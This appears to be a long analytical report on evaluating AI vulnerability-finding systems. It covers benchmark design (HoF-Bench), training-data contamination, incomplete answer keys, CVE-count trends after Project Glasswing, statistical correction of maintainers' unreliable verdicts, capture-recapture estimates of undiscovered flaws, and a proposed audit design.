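AISLE keeps a public list of the CVEs it credits to its AI system. By July 2026 the list had 287 CVEs in 78 projects. Simecek and colleagues turned part of it into HoF-Bench. They chose projects where AISLE had found at least five flaws and where one old version contained enough of them to test together. They dropped any CVE they couldn't confirm in that version, which left 95 CVEs in eight projects. Four, including OpenSSL and curl, are written in C, and the other four are web applications in PHP or JavaScript.

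For each CVE, the AI system under test receives the old code and a list of one to seven files to examine, which always includes the file with the flaw. It doesn't receive the CVE identifier, the description or the fix. A separate model, GPT-5.6 terra, compares the system's findings with the CVE. A finding counts only if it identifies the same faulty code, the same cause, the same condition that the attacker controls and the same harm. GPT-5.6 terra can also label a finding a partial match, which doesn't add to the main score.

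The file list makes the test much easier than a real search, because the files for a typical case total only about 900 lines, while OpenSSL has hundreds of thousands. A high score therefore means that a system can recognise a flaw once somebody has told it which files to check.

### Results by model

Simecek and colleagues tested ten small or inexpensive models in the same simple scanner. Each model examined every case four times, and a CVE counted as found if the model found it at least once. They then repeated the test with an extra step, in which a model first wrote a short briefing on what the code does and where an attacker could reach it.

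| Model | CVEs found with briefing (of 95) | CVEs found without briefing (of 95) | Better result, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | 65 | 65 | 68% (59–77%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 | 56 | 65% (55–74%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58 | 57 | 61% (51–70%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56 | 53 | 59% (49–68%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52 | 48 | 55% (45–64%) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 50 | 49 | 53% (43–62%) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 46 | 47 | 49% (40–59%) |
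| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 42 | 49% (40–59%) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 40 | 42% (33–52%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38 | 36 | 40% (31–50%) |

With only 95 cases, the intervals are wide, so a difference of a few CVEs between two models could easily be due to chance. Results also vary between passes of the same model, and on average one pass found only 68% of the CVEs that the model found in four passes. An evaluator who runs each system once will underrate all of them and may rank them wrongly.

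Different models also miss different flaws. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 CVEs for $66, while four passes of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128.

The median model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws, 63% of the PHP flaws and 31% of the C flaws, so the overall score depends on the mix of projects. That mix depends on where AISLE had looked for flaws and found at least five. If the benchmark had covered only the four C projects, the best model would have scored 62%, and most of the others far less.

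### A vendor's accepted findings

Everyone who wrote HoF-Bench worked for AISLE or was affiliated with it. They disclose this and have published the dataset and raw results, so outsiders can check individual judgements. Nobody has yet compared the judge's decisions with a human's. The judge is an OpenAI model, as are five of the ten models it graded. It wasn't shown which model had written a finding, but it might still give higher grades to a familiar writing style.

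The researchers conclude that finding vulnerabilities depends on the whole system and not on a single call to a model. Their company sells such systems, so it benefits from this conclusion, which the results only partly support. Repeating the scan helped a great deal, but the briefing and extra rounds of checking changed the totals by only a few per cent. The study also didn't use any of the strongest models to look for flaws, so it can't show how much a better model would add.

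The choice of cases creates a further bias that releasing the data can't remove. A flaw could enter HoF-Bench only if AISLE's system had found it and somebody had assigned it a CVE. The benchmark therefore omits flaws that the system missed and those that maintainers fixed quietly or called ordinary bugs. A competitor's product that is good at finding the kinds of flaw AISLE's system overlooks would get no credit for that strength, and it could score worse than a product that resembles AISLE's.

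### Published answers in the training data

CVE records and their fixes are public, so a model trained on either may recall the flaw instead of finding it, which researchers call contamination. HoF-Bench hides the CVE's description but not the project's name, so a model could still recognise the code. Simecek and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

Some of the models were trained too early to have memorized the answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, gives June 2024 as the end of GPT-OSS's training data. AISLE dates one of its early CVEs, in the encryption library wolfSSL, to November 2025. GPT-OSS 120B could hardly have read about AISLE's discoveries, yet it found 52 of the 95 flaws, so a model can do fairly well without remembering the answers. The higher scores of newer models are harder to interpret because DeepSeek and Qwen don't disclose when their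 training data ends, so nobody can separate their results into flaws published before and after that date.

Other benchmarks deal with contamination directly. For each model, *JavaVulBench* (2026) separates CVEs published before the model's training data ended from those published afterwards. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes AnonVul, a set of 132 recent flaws in which the researchers changed names and other clues without changing how the software behaves.

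The evidence on how much contamination matters is mixed. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study in which models had to identify the file containing a bug from the bug report alone. Their accuracy was up to 76% on a famous benchmark and up to 53% on other projects, which suggests they had memorized parts of the benchmark. But in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), models made reasoning errors about as often on CVEs from after their training as on older ones. The review of vulnerability prediction mentions a test in which models sometimes did better on the newer records. Contamination can raise a score, but newer CVEs may also be easier or harder for other reasons.

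Dividing CVEs by date works less well for the latest models. Anthropic's current models have training data up to June 2026, which could include descriptions of most of the flaws in HoF-Bench. New cases are plentiful, since AISLE listed 154 CVEs for November 2026 alone, but a benchmark made from them would be uncontaminated only until the next models came out.

### Real flaws missing from the answer key

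CVE labels cover only the flaws that people knew about when they made the benchmark. If an AI system reports a real flaw that nobody has catalogued, an evaluator who relies on the labels will count the report as a false positive.

This lowers the system's measured precision, the share of its reports that are right. It can also distort recall, the share of known flaws that the system finds. Suppose two AI systems scan a program for which the key lists ten CVEs:

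| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that match a CVE in the key | 6 | 5 |
| Reports of real flaws missing from the key | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong reports | 8 | 5 |
| **Total reports** | **20** | **10** |
| Measured precision | 6/20 = 30% | 5/10 = 50% |
| True precision | 12/20 = 60% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Recall with the original key | 6/10 = 60% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Recall after adding the six new flaws | 12/16 = 75% | 5/16 = 31% |

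System A is more precise than System B, but it looks much worse when scored against the key because its six discoveries count as mistakes. After experts check the unmatched reports and add the six flaws to the key, System B's recall falls from 50% to 31%, although its output hasn't changed. Evaluators can't rank results from before and after such an update together unless they rescore every system.

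Even heavily studied software has uncatalogued flaws. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more vulnerabilities in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE's system found six within days. This is the company's own account, but the flaws received CVEs. An evaluator with a list of every curl flaw known on 24 August would have scored all six as false positives.

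A benchmark's own targets can also contain flaws that aren't in the public record. *MobileCybench* (2026) reports at least 23 such flaws, found while its test was being built from mobile apps and their servers. The apps' maintainers confirmed 12 of them.

Benchmarks differ in how they treat findings that match no CVE. In HoF-Bench's runs with a briefing, the ten models produced about four distinct findings for every CVE they rediscovered. Precision would have been about 25% if Simecek and colleagues had counted the unmatched findings as wrong, but they left them unverified and reported only recall. This is fair to the models, but it can't show whether a model reports many false findings along with the real ones. Every case contains a real flaw, so HoF-Bench also never tests whether a model reports flaws in safe code.

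*RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately vulnerable Python programs, counts any finding that isn't in its answer key as a false positive. This is less risky than with ordinary software, because people planted many of the flaws on purpose, but the key could still be incomplete. RealVuln's 120 traps are a better test of precision, because reporting one is wrong even if the key has gaps. Each trap is code that looks dangerous but that somebody has analysed and found safe, such as a login function whose database library already makes the user's input harmless.

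A system can also find a catalogued flaw and still fail the task because it was assigned a different one. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a model that was looking for one bug in the video software FFmpeg and found another from the same benchmark, because both involved the same file. The attempt counted as a failure. The paper recommends recording such discoveries separately.

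*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) uses the term "ground-truth-relative false positive" for a report that doesn't match the answer key, to avoid blaming the system for the mismatch. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), about AI systems that attack test networks and websites, recommends that experts regularly review unmatched findings and update the key. This is the most convincing remedy, but it brings back the human triage that an answer key was supposed to replace.

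In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems in vulnerability research. Their main ratings use the share of a system's findings that a maintainer, vendor or independent reviewer confirms, rather than lists of known flaws, so a confirmed new discovery counts in the system's favour. They chose precision over recall because nobody knows how many flaws a system missed. They accept results from benchmarks with prepared targets only as supporting evidence.

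### Wrong labels in older datasets

Many labels in earlier datasets were wrong. Big-Vul (2020) and similar datasets often labelled a function as vulnerable because the fix for a CVE had changed it, but a fix can also change harmless code. *VulValidate* (2026) tested 35,849 functions that older datasets had labelled vulnerable. It confirmed 57% of the labels and corrected 19%, and most of the rest remained undecided. The results varied greatly by dataset, with 92% of labels confirmed in PrimeVul and 43% corrected in Big-Vul.

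Running the reproducers catches many such errors. *ARVO* (2026) did this for flaws from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service for open-source software, and identified 1,519 faulty records. One flaw remained open for about two years while its record listed it as fixed. *X.js* (2026), a newer benchmark for Node.js software, runs the reproducer in each published advisory before using the advisory. In a manual check of 100 advisories that passed, all were valid.

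### Counting CVEs after Project Glasswing

Researchers can use CVE counts without a complete list of flaws, but they need to know why a count changed. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records that CNAs published from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. A company whose CVE count doubled in 2026 may therefore only have followed the general trend.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tried to separate the effect of Mythos from this trend. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic, with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch in April 2026. Anthropic bars the Chinese firms from all its models.

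The method is called difference-in-differences. If one group's CVE count grows from 100 to 150 and another's from 10 to 12, the counts have grown by factors of 1.5 and 1.2. The first factor is 25% higher, and the method attributes that 25% to access to the model. This is right only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but Mosk repeated the calculation with a pretend launch a year earlier, when there should have been no effect.

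| Comparison | Estimated effect on CVEs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate estimate for Opus 4.6 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, until May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Chinese firms, pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% | −21% to +18% |

The first estimate means that access to Mythos more than doubled the firms' disclosures. But Anthropic had also released a public model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February, and Chinese firms couldn't use that either. When Mosk estimated the two effects separately, the part due to Mythos fell to 63%. The first estimate may therefore combine the effects of both models.

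The third comparison uses firms more like those in Glasswing, but it stops in May because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in June without naming them. The short period probably explains much of the lower estimate. Compared with the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures were also up by only 27% and 68% in their first two months of access. Oracle, one of the 26 firms, went from 28 CVEs a month before the launch to 719 a month from June to September.

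Standard methods can understate the uncertainty in a group of only thirteen firms. Mosk calculated the interval for the first estimate in twelve ways, and only one of the intervals included zero. The result doesn't depend on any single company. Google's monthly CVEs rose from 70 before the launch to 671 after June, but leaving Google out lowers the estimate only to about 100%.

Because Mosk compares each firm with its own past, lasting differences in how CNAs assign identifiers don't affect the results, but a change in practice would. If a firm stopped grouping its memory bugs under one identifier in the month it received Mythos, its count would rise without any new discoveries. Mosk did check whether firms were releasing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that most of the flaws were new.

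### CVEs without a named finder

Mosk's main estimates depend only on which firms had access to the model, so they don't require knowing which flaws AI found. This is a sensible approach because the credits field in the official CVE List names a finder for only 43% of the records that Mosk collected.

To identify who found the additional flaws, Mosk searched vendors' advisories, bounty programmes and code-change notes, which raised the share with a known finder to 73%. A flaw counts as an internal discovery if a credited person or team works for the affected vendor, or if the vendor says it found the flaw itself. A Chrome flaw credited to Google's AI system Big Sleep would therefore be internal. An AI system from outside the vendor counts as another organisation. If a credit says a person found the flaw "using Claude", the person is recorded as the finder and Claude as a tool.

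The averages for a Glasswing firm show how much the missing credits matter:

| Finder | CVEs a month before access | CVEs a month after access | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own team | 3.9 | 31.9 | 32% |
| Outsiders | 17.9 | 54.0 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 | 26% |
| **All** | **29.2** | **115.5** | **100%** |

The firms' own teams account for 32% of the increase if outsiders found all the flaws with no known finder, and 58% if the teams found them all. Mosk also tried counting a flaw as internal when the vendor's own advisory lists it without crediting anybody, or when a Linux kernel fix names no reporter, which gives 41%. Internal discoveries rose under each assumption, but the size of the increase depends partly on how firms write credits.

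Missing credits are a bigger problem for Mosk's findings about outside researchers. Those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported an estimated 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, with an interval from about 7% to 80%. If the firms became less careful about crediting people as their workload grew, uncredited reports could explain some of this decline. The researchers' output at these firms had also been declining gradually since early 2025.

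Lbath and colleagues tried to count AI discoveries directly. They found 268 CVE records from 2025 that name an AI system as the finder, and 2,290 from the first ten months of 2026. They treat the second figure, about 2.6% of all records in that period, as a lower bound because most records don't name a tool. The share stayed between 2.4% and 2.8% in every quarter of 2026, while the monthly number of CVEs nearly quadrupled. Records that name AI therefore grew about as fast as the rest, but this doesn't establish how much of the increase AI caused.

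The count also depends on what qualifies as an AI discovery. Mozilla credited the Firefox flaw CVE-2026-6746 to seven people using Claude, and under Mosk's rules those people are the finders. Lbath and colleagues include records whose credits name an AI system, so they would probably count this flaw as an AI discovery. They recommend that CVE records name the tool that found each flaw. To be useful for measuring AI, the records would also have to show whether the tool found the flaw or only helped write the report.

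## Estimating a model's accuracy from unreliable verdicts

Maintainers, CNAs and bounty sponsors all make mistakes, so the share of an AI system's reports that they accept can differ from the share that describe real vulnerabilities. An evaluator who knows how often they accept invalid reports and reject valid ones can calculate the share that are valid from the share accepted. But evaluators rarely know these error rates, and many reports never get a verdict.

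### From accepted reports to real ones

Let p be the share of reports that describe real vulnerabilities. The judges accept a fraction Se of these (their sensitivity). They reject a fraction Sp of the other reports (their specificity), so they wrongly accept the remaining 1 − Sp. Adding the correct and the wrong acceptances gives q, the share of all reports that the judges accept:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

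Collecting the terms with p gives q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to a 1978 paper.

The invented maintainers who accepted 38 of 200 reports (19%) had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. The formula gives (0.19 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%, which is the true share of valid reports.

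In spring 2026 curl's maintainers were confirming 15–16% of reports, so take q = 15.5%. Suppose that their sensitivity is 90% and their specificity 97%. Then p = 0.125 / 0.87, or about 14%. Now suppose that overwork has cut their sensitivity to 50%. The same 15.5% then implies p = 0.125 / 0.47, or about 27%. These error rates are assumptions, chosen only to show the arithmetic. Other assumptions give very different answers:

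| Assumed sensitivity | Specificity 99% | Specificity 97% | Specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| 70% | 21% | 19% | 9% |
| 50% | 30% | 27% | 14% |

Specificity matters so much because most of the reports do not describe real vulnerabilities. If the maintainers accepted 10% of these false reports, more than half of the reports they accepted would be false.

If judges do better than chance, the accepted share q must lie between 1 − Sp and Se, which rules out some error rates. At q = 15.5%, specificity can't be below 84.5%, because judges would then accept more than 15.5% even if the model were always wrong. The formula gives a negative estimate in such cases, and Edwards and colleagues advise leaving those combinations out of the range of estimates.

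The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of reports. With 100 reports and known error rates, the 14% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the 27% has a margin of about 15. The margin grows as Se + Sp approaches 1, because the judges then accept real and false reports at nearly the same rate, and at exactly 1 their verdicts contain no information about p.

Uncertainty about maintainers' error rates can limit the precision of an accuracy estimate more than the number of reports does. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study used to measure the test's specificity included only 32 women without HIV. An evaluator who used only 32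 false reports to measure how often maintainers wrongly accept them would face the same problem.

### The search for measured error rates

No published study appears to have measured the sensitivity and specificity of maintainers who judge vulnerability reports. Zheng and colleagues measured how often language models agreed with reviewers on HackerOne, but they treated the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so their figures can't show how often the reviewers were wrong.

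The closest existing work tests an automated judge. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for flaws in 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without its source code. The judge first replays each reported crash on fresh virtual machines. A language model then uses the results to assess whether the report explains the crash correctly.

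To test the judge, the researchers gave it 30 published reports of real kernel flaws and 30 reports that paired a real crash with a deliberately wrong explanation. Some of the wrong explanations blamed a different defect in the same program, an error that is easy to miss. With GPT-6 Sol as the language model, the judge made no mistakes in 540 queries. With Claude Opus 5, it accepted one of the wrong explanations in four queries.

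These 540 queries involved only 60 reports, each judged nine times, so they are much weaker evidence than 540 separate cases. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of false reports would still correctly reject 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. The result is also weak evidence of how maintainers would judge reports, because the benchmark counts almost any kernel crash that an ordinary user can trigger. It doesn't test whether a judge can tell if a real bug is a vulnerability, which is the decision that causes most of the trouble at curl.

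Researchers who use language models as judges have adopted the same formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which consists of cases that people have also judged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires these cases to be independent of the cases being evaluated. An evaluator of vulnerability finders could estimate maintainers' sensitivity and specificity in the same way, but would first need experts whose verdicts are more reliable than the maintainers'.

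### Error rates that change

The formula uses one sensitivity and one specificity for every report, but maintainers' error rates probably vary. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of disease monitoring, notes that the estimator is unbiased in large samples only if the test's error rates stay constant.

Suppose that 20% of an AI system's reports are real in both a quiet month and a busy one. The maintainers' specificity is 97% in both months, but their sensitivity falls from 90% in the quiet month to 50% in the busy one, so the share of reports they accept falls from 20.4% to 12.4%. An evaluator who used the quiet month's sensitivity to correct both acceptance rates would wrongly estimate that the share of real reports had fallen from 20% to 11%.

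Error rates can also differ between AI systems in the same month. Suppose that 30% of system A's reports are real but describe subtle flaws, so maintainers recognise only 60% of them. Only 22% of system B's reports are real, but maintainers recognise 90% of those. If maintainers also accept 3% of each system's false reports, they accept 20% of A's reports overall and 22% of B's, so the worse system appears more accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) allows evaluators to reuse one calibration for several models only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

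The reporter's reputation may also affect the error rates. Among reports that Zheng and colleagues' best model rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation ones. Skilled reporters probably send more valid reports, so even fair reviewers would accept more of their reports that the model rejected. But if leniency toward high-reputation reporters explains part of the difference, established companies and newcomers need separate error rates.

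The formula fails when q = 0. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23, and no correction can recover the missing defects from that result. A project that discards AI-written reports unread also has q = 0, because it accepts none of them, even those that describe real vulnerabilities.

### Reports without a verdict

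The formula doesn't account for pending reports. Evaluators often leave them out, which is safe only if pending and decided reports are equally likely to be real. Without that assumption, evaluators can still calculate a lower limit on accuracy by counting every pending report as false, and an upper limit by counting every one as real.

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide real figures in *Copilot or Culprit?*. They studied 120,918 bug reports, most of them not about security, from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They found 396 reports of AI-discovered bugs and classified the maintainers' responses as valid, invalid or uncertain. They also submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs themselves. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

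| | AI-discovered bugs in the 101 projects | Researchers' own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 37 |
| Rejected | 48 | 2 |
| No clear verdict | 247 | 14 |
| **Accepted share of decided reports** | **68%** | **95%** |
| Share if all others are false | 26% | 70% |
| Share if all others are real | 88% | 96% |

The limits for the 396 reports are 62 points apart, and correcting the verdicts for errors would move them by much less than that. With the sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 97% assumed earlier, about 111 of the 149 decided reports would be real, and the limits would become 28% and 90%. The same calculation for the candidates on Anthropic's November dashboard, using the security firms' verdicts, gives limits of 16% and 99%.

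Waiting for maintainers to close a report doesn't always produce a verdict. Maintainers had closed 160 of the AI-discovered reports within 90 days, but 96 of those had no clear verdict, and 71 of the 96 had no comments at all, so closed reports can't be counted as rejected. Among all reports that involved AI, including bugs that people discovered and used AI to describe, the undecided share rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. The valid share of decided reports also rose over that period, but this could partly reflect which reports maintainers chose to decide.

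An evaluator who knows why some reports get verdicts can narrow the limits. In the HIV example, 19 of the 244 women refused the test, and they differed from the others in age and education. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled those who had refused. An evaluator could give more weight to decided reports that resemble the pending ones in project, severity and type of flaw. This works only if, among similar reports, real and false ones are equally likely to get a verdict. If maintainers put off the hardest reports, and those are more often real, the weighted estimate will still be too low. Having experts judge a random sample of the pending reports avoids that assumption.

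### Duplicates and batches

Counting duplicates as failures makes an AI system look less accurate than it is, and so does leaving them out. Suppose a system sends 100 reports, of which 40 are real, and 15 of the real ones are duplicates. If the maintainers judge perfectly, counting the duplicates as failures gives an accuracy of 25%, and leaving them out gives 25 of 85, or 29%. The evaluator gets the correct 40% only by giving each duplicate the same verdict as the original report.

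Liu and colleagues include duplicates among the possible reasons for an invalid verdict, so some of their 48 rejected reports may describe real bugs.

An evaluator also has to use the same unit of counting throughout. *MobileCybench* reports that AI agents triggered a flaw in 77 test configurations, but these involved only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. If an evaluator measures the maintainers' sensitivity per distinct vulnerability and their accepted share per report, the formula mixes two different units. *Catching One in Five* warns of a similar mismatch in its own illustration, which uses a sensitivity measured for patterns of error, although the formula needs one for single turns of a conversation.

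When reports arrive in batches, an evaluator may have fewer independent verdicts than reports. An AI scanner may send ten reports about the same coding habit, for example, and the maintainers may settle all ten with one decision. The accepted share can still be right on average, but it is less precise. Suppose that 100 reports arrive in ten batches of ten, and that the correlation between verdicts in the same batch is 0.5. Statisticians divide the number of reports by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 18 independent reports. At an accepted share of 15.5%, the 95% margin of error grows from 7 percentage points to about 17.

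Liu and colleagues handled a related problem by recalculating their results 5,000 times, each time drawing whole projects at random instead of single reports. When they compared reports from the same project and quarter, the valid share was 11 percentage points lower for AI-discovered reports than for reports without known AI involvement, with an interval of 2.5 to 17 points. An evaluator could resample batches in the same way.

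### Mistakes and different definitions

So far we have treated every report as either real or not, and judges as sometimes wrong. That fits some cases well. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a report generated with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alleged that an attacker could make the program Browser-use fetch data from an address of the attacker's choosing. A project member replied that the address was fixed in the code. Anyone could check this by reading the code, and a judge who accepted the report would have been mistaken.

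*VulValidate* gives an example from an older dataset, which contained only 23 lines of a 129-line function. Those lines ran without trouble because the faulty memory access was in the missing part. A judge who saw only the extract would have called the function safe.

In other cases the judges know the same facts but apply different rules. *VulValidate* compared its decisions on 92 functions with manual labels from an earlier study and found 21 disagreements. In ten of these, *VulValidate* had confirmed a security fault in the function, while the earlier researchers had decided that the code change was not a security fix. Both can be right, because *VulValidate* judged what the function does and the earlier study judged why developers changed it.

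Agreement rates alone can't show whether disagreements come from mistakes or from different definitions. Two studies had people check the same 70 functions, and the studies' verdicts agreed on 77% of them. Chance alone would have produced 49% agreement, so the verdicts were 55% of the way from chance to perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.55). If the studies were equally accurate and every disagreement came from independent mistakes, each study was right about 87% of the time, but both could have been right every time by their own rules if they only disagreed because their definitions differed.

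Feng and colleagues make the same point about the agreed severity ratings in their study, because nobody knows how often independent experts would have given the same ratings. The researchers suggest collecting ratings and reasons from several experts, and accepting any answer that at least one sound argument supports.

The formula can't resolve a disagreement over definitions. Suppose experts examine 100 reports and agree that 25 describe vulnerabilities and 60 don't. The other 15 depend on whether a crash caused by a hostile server counts as a vulnerability. The share of real vulnerabilities is 25% under the narrow rule and 40% under the broad one, and further study won't reveal a single correct figure. An evaluator has to choose a definition before estimating p. Otherwise, curl's deliberate refusals would count as mistakes by the Linux kernel's standard, and curl's sensitivity would look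 poor even if its maintainers were neither overworked nor careless.

To find out which kind of disagreement they have, evaluators can give both judges the same evidence and written definition, then ask them again. Disagreements that disappear when the judges share evidence were about facts. If a disagreement disappears only when the judges share a definition, evaluators should report a separate result for each definition.

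### Flaws that nobody reported

Maintainers judge only the reports they receive. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for its automated triage. If an AI system reports 20 real flaws, the maintainers' verdicts will be the same whether the program contains 25 flaws or 2,000.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish were in both. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same idea for software. One team looks for vulnerabilities but leaves them unfixed, and a second team then searches the same code. The estimate is called the Lincoln index.

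Suppose that finder A reports 40 real flaws, finder B reports 30, and 12 are in both lists. B found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If B is equally good at finding the flaws that A missed, B's 30 flaws are also 30% of the total, so the total is 100. In general,

total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both

The two finders together found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered. A found 40 of the estimated 100 flaws, so its estimated recall is 40%, a figure that no maintainer's verdict could provide.

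The method assumes that the two searches are independent, which is unlikely for similar AI tools. For example, a program might have 40 easy flaws and 60 hard ones. If two AI systems each find 75% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, each finds 36, and they share about 23, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of 36 × 36 / 23, or about 56, instead of the actual 100. By that estimate, about seven flaws remain undiscovered, but the actual number is 51.

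This happens even if the two systems never exchange information, because the same kinds of flaw are easy for both. Human finders have this problem too. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that some types of vulnerability in Chromium and Firefox were significantly more likely than others to be rediscovered. AI systems with similar training and tools may overlap even more in which flaws they find and miss.

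The finders may also learn from each other. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of those flaws in public. Popular AI tools may have led everyone to the same flaws, so an evaluator who treated the searches as independent could wrongly conclude that other people had already found a third of all the kernel's flaws. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the kernel's developers have moved AI-found bugs to a public process because AI keeps finding the same ones so quickly. Later finders can now read the earlier reports, so their searches will be even less independent.

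Evaluators must also recognise when two reports describe the same flaw. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this requirement as one reason the fish method doesn't work for fuzzing, which looks for crashes by feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. Kim and colleagues grouped 48 reports of ten known Windows flaws by the list of functions that were running at the time of the crash, and got 20 groups instead of ten. If evaluators overlook half of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimated total doubles from 100 to 200.

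The method can be tried roughly on the Windows benchmark. Kim and colleagues identified 228 flaws in the version they tested that Microsoft fixed in the following nine months. Findings from the seven AI models matched 58 of these fixes. The models also found 70 distinct defects that still crashed the newer version. If each matched fix counts as one defect, the models found 128 in total, and the Lincoln index gives 228 × 128 / 58, or about 500 flaws. About 200 of those would be unknown to both Microsoft and the models.

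That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Three programs that read disk formats account for 75% of the models' findings but only 40% of Microsoft's fixes, so the two groups were partly looking in different places. This lowers the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Flaws that are easy for everyone to find raise the overlap and make the estimate too low. The benchmark does establish that seven models together found only a quarter of the flaws that Microsoft later fixed.

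*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) argues that there are infinitely many vulnerabilities, so asking how many remain is the wrong question. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by asking something narrower, such as how many of the flaws other people find in the next year had already been reported by the AI system.

### A better audit

To estimate an AI system's accuracy, an evaluator should start from a complete list of its submissions, including those withdrawn, unanswered or closed as duplicates. If people filter the findings before submission, the list should also include the ones they removed. The 53 reports by Liu and colleagues all went through an internal review, in which people reran each reproducer and checked that the test itself hadn't caused the fault. The reports' 70% acceptance rate therefore measures the AI system and its reviewers together.

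Next, the evaluator writes down a definition of a vulnerability for each project, along with the project's threat model, and keeps both fixed during the audit. Several experts then independently review a random sample of the submissions. They shouldn't know which AI system wrote a report, who sent it or what the maintainers decided. AI systems have recognisable writing styles, so somebody may have to rewrite the reports in a common format and check that this hasn't changed any claims.

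*VulValidate* used part of this design to check its own decisions. Two reviewers examined the same 581 randomly chosen cases without seeing the original decisions, first separately and then together. They supported 545 of the decisions, contradicted 12 and found too little evidence to judge 24. Allowing that third answer is valuable because reviewers who must answer yes or no will hide their uncertainty. Both reviewers co-wrote the paper, though, and an audit of a commercial product would need outside reviewers.

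The sample should include enough reports from each group of verdicts. Suppose that an AI system has sent 1,000 reports and the experts examine 50 from each group:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Real in the sample of 50 | Estimated real reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 150 | 44 (88%) | 132 |
| Rejected | 650 | 5 (10%) | 65 |
| Pending | 200 | 15 (30%) | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **257** |

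About 26% of the reports are real, although the maintainers accepted only 15%. The evaluator can calculate the first figure without knowing the maintainers' error rates, and can now estimate those rates too. Among decided reports, the maintainers accepted 132 of about 197 that were real (a sensitivity of 67%) and rejected 585 of about 603 that were not (a specificity of 97%).

The estimate is least certain for the rejected reports. Finding five real reports in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 21%, or between 28 and 139 real reports among the 650 rejected. An evaluator with money for more expert judgements should spend most of it on rejected reports.

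Experts make mistakes too, so the evaluator should mix in planted reports whose status is already known. Some should describe real flaws that the experts haven't seen, and others should be false. The false ones should resemble mistakes that AI systems really make, because easy fakes would make the experts look more accurate than they are. For example, a false report could give the wrong explanation for a real crash, or flag harmless code that has a worrying comment, like the code the maintainer of Little CMS used to catch careless reporters. If the experts make no mistakes on 30 false reports, their true error rate on such reports could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 false reports with no mistakes.

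Sending planted reports to volunteer maintainers without asking would waste their time, and they already have too many reports. Evaluators should instead mix the planted reports into the experts' cases, or pay maintainers who agree to take part without knowing which reports are planted.

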